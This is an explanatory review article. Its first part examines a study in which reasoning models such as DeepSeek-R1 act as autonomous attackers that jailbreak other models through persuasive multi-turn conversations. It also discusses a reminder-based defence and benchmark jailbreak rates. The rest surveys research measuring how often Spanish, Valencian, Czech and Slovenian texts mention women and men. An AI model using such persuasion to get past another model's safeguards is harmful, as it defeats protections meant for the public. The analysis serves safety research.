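The headline jailbreak success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests reached the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. It is not the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak. If each pairing had a 10% chance of success on each request, independently of the others, about 98% of requests would still succeed in at least one pairing. Even in cybercrime, the category where the attackers did best, only 7.89% of the targets' answers got the top score.

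Among the target models, Claude 4 Sonnet reached the top score on 2.86% of the requests (2 of 70) against all four attackers combined, compared with 61.43% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with 90% of the requests against at least one target, and Qwen3 235B with 12.86%.

### Has alignment regressed?

Hagendorff and colleagues see this as an "alignment regression," in which models get better at undermining other models' safeguards as they get better at reasoning. They ran two control experiments to find out what made the attacks work.

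In one test, they put the 70 requests directly to the targets. No target's average harm score exceeded 0.56, so the conversations clearly raised the scores. In the other, they used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker. The average harm score was 0.885 on a random subset of the requests, and 4 of 900 answers got the top score. The researchers conclude that a high success rate requires advanced reasoning.

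DeepSeek-R1's average of 1.845 supports them, because it shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 235B's result does not, because it is also a reasoning model but averaged only 0.55, less than DeepSeek-V3. It often gave away its plan or confused its role. Although the comparison is loose because DeepSeek-V3 was tested on only some of the requests, it shows that reasoning doesn't guarantee a good attacker. One weak attacker without reasoning also doesn't show that all such models would fail.

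The attackers did not seem to succeed when their instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target. When given the full instructions, they mostly used the kinds of persuasion those instructions suggested. "Autonomous" therefore describes the conversations accurately, but people did some of the planning.

Showing a regression would also require measurements over time, and the study compares models at a single point. Targets can improve along with attackers. When Ford and colleagues repeated an earlier English test on newer models, attack success had fallen in three of four model families, although the test used fixed single messages, which are easier to resist than a persistent opponent. Hagendorff and colleagues have shown that some reasoning models make cheap and effective attackers, but not that safeguards as a whole are getting worse.

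They also tested a defence that adds a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the model to refuse if the conversation has turned towards harm. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten random requests, 5 of 900 messages (0.6%) led to a top score. The main result counts requests rather than messages, and by that measure between one and five of the ten requests succeeded (10% to 50%), compared with 90% of all 70 requests without the reminder. The defence probably helps a good deal, but much less than 0.6% suggests. The researchers leave open whether it would also make models refuse harmless requests.

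### How current models do

Newer tests try to measure how often models refuse harmless requests. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers, and gives the first share more weight. A model that refused everything would not get the top score. Four of the index's five tests are adapted from public ones, and the fifth checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common attack techniques are used. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

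According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan, attempts to get help with chemical weapons broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. In a public contest in November 2026, the rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are per attempt, so they can't be compared with the 97.14% reported by Hagendorff and colleagues, and they seem to understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, someone with a 1.4% chance each time would have about an even chance of succeeding within 50 attempts.

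## Measuring how often texts in gendered languages mention women and men

Derner's research on gender also covers Czech, Slovenian and Valencian, the languages in which models most often answered harmful requests sent as pictures. While at ELLIS Alicante, he and his co-authors began counting how often texts mention women and men. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) examined Spanish and Valencian texts of the kind that developers use to train language models. They posted the study in June 2024, and a workshop version followed in August 2025.

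Gender representation bias is an imbalance in how often a body of text refers to women and to men. Derner and his co-authors judge this imbalance against each gender's share of the population, following the definition in *On the Relationship of Social Gender Equality and Grammatical Gender* by Biesialska, Solans and colleagues. Stereotyping is a separate bias that ties a gender to particular roles or traits. For example, a text that mentions five male doctors and one female doctor underrepresents women but doesn't stereotype them. If the text instead mentions five male doctors and five female nurses, it represents both genders equally, but their jobs follow a stereotype.

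In practice, models can write about women more often than men and still follow gender stereotypes. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for English stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, while men reached that share for only five. Yet the ranking of occupations by share of male main characters matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched US employment figures.

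### Why English methods fail in Spanish

English marks gender on few words, mostly pronouns such as "she" and nouns such as "man". Researchers can therefore roughly estimate how often an English text mentions women and men by counting words from short female and male lists, a method called gender polarity.

Every Spanish noun has a grammatical gender, even nouns for objects, such as *mesa* (table, feminine) and *coche* (car, masculine). Counting all masculine and feminine nouns therefore doesn't show how often a text mentions men and women. Two short lists of male and female words would miss most references to people, because Spanish has separate words for a male and a female teacher, lawyer or neighbour. In one sample of European Parliament debates, Derner and colleagues found 1.13 masculine words for each feminine one overall, but 3.98 among the words for people, which made up only a tenth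 of the total.

Masculine plurals are also hard to count, because *los profesores* can mean a group of male teachers or a group of men and women. The second usage is called the generic masculine.

### From a sentence to a ratio

Derner and colleagues give a language model one sentence at a time, along with five worked examples, and ask it to do three things in a single answer:

1. Find all the nouns and pronouns, leaving out surnames.
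2. Decide whether each one refers to a person.
3. State whether its grammatical gender is masculine or feminine.

They ignore adjectives, whose gender normally follows the noun. To get the ratio, they divide the number of masculine words for people by the number of feminine ones.

In the sentence *La profesora saludó a los alumnos en la puerta* ("The teacher greeted the pupils at the door"), the model should find three nouns. *Profesora* refers to a person and is feminine, *alumnos* refers to people and is masculine, and *puerta* isn't counted because a door isn't a person. The ratio of feminine to masculine nouns that refer to people is therefore 1 to 1.

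The method counts *alumnos* ("pupils") as masculine even if the pupils include girls. Because it counts words rather than people, *alumnos* counts once however many pupils there are, and one man can count several times. In one worked example, a phrase meaning "my colleague Mr Allan Hofmann" adds three masculine words.

### Spanish and Valencian texts

The Spanish texts came from four public collections with English translations. The Valencian texts were official documents gathered to train a model called Aitana. The researchers drew two random samples of 1,000 sentences from each Spanish collection and from each of three groups of Valencian documents.

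| Texts | Language | Masculine words per feminine word (two samples) | English version, by gender polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament debates | Spanish | 3.98 and 3.94 | 1.39 and 1.46 |
| Web pages (CCAligned) | Spanish | 4.03 and 4.54 | 1.07 and 1.07 |
| Global Voices news and stories | Spanish | 4.48 and 4.39 | 1.43 and 1.43 |
| News (WMT-News) | Spanish | 6.04 and 5.22 | 3.08 and 3.44 |
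| University of Alicante bulletin | Valencian | 2.21 and 2.88 | None |
| Valencian government journal and historical documents | Valencian | 2.72 and 2.41 | None |
| Valencian Parliament debates and committees | Valencian | 2.38 and 2.03 | None |

Masculine words outnumber feminine ones in every sample, but the three Valencian groups can't be ranked confidently because the two samples from the university bulletin differ by 30%. The lower Valencian ratios also don't show that the language itself is more balanced, because the Spanish and Valencian texts are of different kinds. Derner and colleagues suggest that official documents may follow more inclusive conventions.

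Some Spanish nouns keep the same gender whoever they describe. *Persona* (person) and *víctima* (victim) are feminine even when they refer to a man. The researchers count such words by their grammatical gender and note that the 350 they found make up only 5.8% of the words for people. But 258 of them are feminine, almost a quarter of all the feminine words counted. Leaving out all 350 raises the ratio of masculine to feminine words across the Spanish samples from 4.6 to 5.9, so in this respect the published figures understate the imbalance.

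To choose a model for the counting, the team labelled 100 Spanish sentences by hand and compared five models against the labels. They used the F-score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90%, a preview version of it 87%, GPT-4o 85%, Llama 3.3 81% and Qwen 2.5 78%. On 100 Valencian sentences, GPT-4 Turbo scored 84%.

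These scores are good overall, but they cover every noun and pronoun, and most of those refer to things. Derner and colleagues don't report a separate score for words about people, the only words used in the ratio. All the Spanish test sentences came from the European Parliament, so they are weaker evidence of how well the method works on news and web pages.

### Passing the imbalance on to a model

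The researchers also tested whether training on unbalanced text changes what a model writes. GPT-4o wrote stories only about men and stories only about women, in Spanish, Valencian and English. The team used these stories to make three training sets of 5,000 sentences for each language: one all male, one all female and one split equally between the two. They trained three small open models briefly on each set, for fewer than 20 steps, then had the models continue ten story openings set in places such as a parliament, a hospital and a hair salon.

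| Extra training | Spanish | Valencian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 to 3.4 | 3.2 to 3.8 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Stories about men | 3.8 to 4.7 | 4.5 to 6.6 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Equal mixture | 1.9 to 2.1 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Stories about women | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.1 |

*Masculine references per feminine reference in the models' stories; each range covers the three models.*

The effect goes in the same direction for all three models in all three languages, which is strong evidence that a small amount of new text can shift the balance. It is weaker evidence about where the original imbalance came from, because the team did not train any model on the corpora they had measured, and their all-male stories had a ratio of about 100 to 1, far more extreme than anything in those corpora.

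The team calls training on text with the opposite bias a promising remedy. It brought the models close to parity, while the equal mixture left them at about 2 to 1 in Spanish. But parity probably depended on the amount of training, because a short run on stories about women offset the models' existing preference for men, and a longer one might well make them favor women. The team checked that the stories remained varied, but not whether the added women had stereotyped roles.

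### Stories in Czech and Slovenian

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts*, applied the idea to texts that models write. They asked six models per language for 100 short stories, each with a different setting, such as a call centre, a wedding or a courtroom. They chose the settings to be neutral as a group, though not individually.

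Czech and Slovenian also mark gender on adjectives and on many verbs, so the researchers counted those too. In their example, *Petra se nadechla a zvedla sluchátko* ("Petra took a breath and picked up the phone"), the name and both verbs count as feminine words. They told the judge to leave out general words such as *osoba* (person), which avoids the problem with *persona* in the Spanish study.

| Model that wrote the stories | Czech | Slovenian |
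|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.77 | 1.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.11 | 2.22 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 3.01 | Not tested |
| GaMS 1B | Not tested | 1.71 |

*Masculine words per feminine word.*

Each ratio comes from thousands of words, but the words are not independent, because a story repeats its main character's gender in verb after verb. If a coin toss decided the gender of 100 main characters, 60 could easily be men, a ratio of 1.5. The results for GPT-4o mini and Gemma are therefore compatible with parity, while the ratio for Mistral's Czech stories is far outside that range.

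Derner and Batistič find a stronger male skew in Czech and suggest that Czech may use the generic masculine more, or that the difference may reflect gender equality in the two countries. Most of the gap comes from Mistral and Qwen, and Llama 4 Scout shows a slight difference in the opposite direction. Poor Czech is another possible cause. If a small model defaults to masculine endings where its grammar is unreliable, its stories will look more male even when they are about women.

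Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 27B in English, and both models wrote mostly about women. Both the language and the counting method may explain some of the difference. Chen and colleagues counted one main character per story, while Derner and Batistič counted every gendered word, so feminine verbs describing a heroine can offset many masculine words for colleagues and customers. The prompt also matters. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) used prompts containing stereotyped traits and found more male than female cues in every model's stories, by 0.61 to 0.39 on average. One of those models was GPT-4o, which Chen and colleagues also tested.

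### How to count the generic masculine

Counting *los profesores* as male could exaggerate the imbalance, since the phrase often means all the teachers. Derner and his co-authors respond that using the masculine for mixed groups makes women less visible. They also say that naming both groups, as in *profesores y profesoras*, has become the new standard, and cite guidelines from UN Women. The guidelines are weak support for that claim because they recommend a usage and don't measure how people write.

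Derner and Batistič's better answer is that readers tend to picture men. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, describe an experiment by Pascal Gygax and colleagues in which French and German speakers read masculine plural names of occupations. They tended to imagine men, even for occupations that people associate with women. English speakers, who read nouns without gender, relied on the stereotype of each occupation instead.

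This justifies giving the generic masculine some weight as a mention of men, but not necessarily as much as a word for a particular man. The difference also affects the remedy, because an editor can change *los profesores* to a form that includes women without changing the facts, but can't do that to a report about a male minister.

Doyen and Todirascu tried to isolate masculine generics in French by filtering out texts about particular men. They then looked for these generics in the answers of six models. On average, 28% of answers contained one when the question did not, and 79% when it did. Of two human-written collections, one had a lower rate than all the models and the other had about the same rate as them.

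Derner and colleagues did not label generic uses of the masculine separately, so they can't be subtracted from the Spanish ratios. Generics would have to make up about 78% of masculine references for the remainder to match the number of feminine ones. The English translations offer a rough clue, though the researchers warn against comparing the two methods directly. English seldom uses masculine pronouns for mixed groups, yet the news samples still had more than three male words for each female one, so the news articles probably do mention men more often than women. The web pages were almost balanced in English, but that result comes from about 30 words per sample.

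### A biased model as the judge

Language models have gender biases of their own, which could distort their measurements of bias. The risk is smaller here than in many tasks, because a Spanish or Czech word usually shows its gender in its ending or in the words around it. The model has to guess only when the form is ambiguous, as with *colega* (colleague), and it might then favor the masculine. The five worked examples in the Spanish study could encourage this, since they label 14 words for people as masculine and two as feminine.

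Derner and Batistič used separate models to write and judge the stories, so that no model assessed its own output. The separation is incomplete because OpenAI made both judges (GPT-4.1 for Czech and GPT-4o for Slovenian) and one of the writers, GPT-4o mini. The judges had F-scores of 0.83 and 0.79 when compared with the researchers' own labels on five stories per language. These scores cover only words about people, so they are more informative than the scores in the Spanish study.

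An F-score doesn't show whether the errors favour one gender. If a judge missed a fifth of the feminine words in a balanced text and made no other mistakes, the ratio would be 1.25, almost exactly GPT-4o mini's result in Czech. Errors of that size could not produce Mistral's 5.11. Comparing the judge's ratio with the human one on the human-labelled sentences would test for this bias, but the paper reports only the F-scores.

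### Parity or the real share

Derner and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as ideal because roughly half the population is female. This is a demanding standard for a factual record. If 30% of a parliament's members were women and the minutes referred to every member equally often, the ratio would be 2.3, and the minutes could not reach 1 without becoming inaccurate.

Derner and colleagues are more concerned with what happens after training. They argue that a model trained mostly on references to men may underrepresent women in the text it generates, which makes a skewed picture seem normal. That is a good reason to balance a training collection as a whole, even if every document in it is accurate. But it doesn't show that the minutes are biased, which is better judged against the real share of women in the parliament.

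Parity is a more natural target for the Czech and Slovenian stories, because fiction does not have to match a factual record. Chen and colleagues instead compared their stories with US employment figures, and found that the share of male characters in GPT-4o's stories was on average 19 percentage points below the share of men in each occupation. Whether that is a fault depends on whether stories should reflect the actual workforce. *Gender Representation in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that gender bias is not a simple, measurable construct, because it varies with the language, the model and the kind of stereotype.

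A single ratio can also show parity when women and men appear in different settings. The settings in the Czech and Slovenian study include a fire station and a nursery school. A model that put only men in the first and only women in the second could score a perfect 1, so adding a separate ratio for each setting would be useful.
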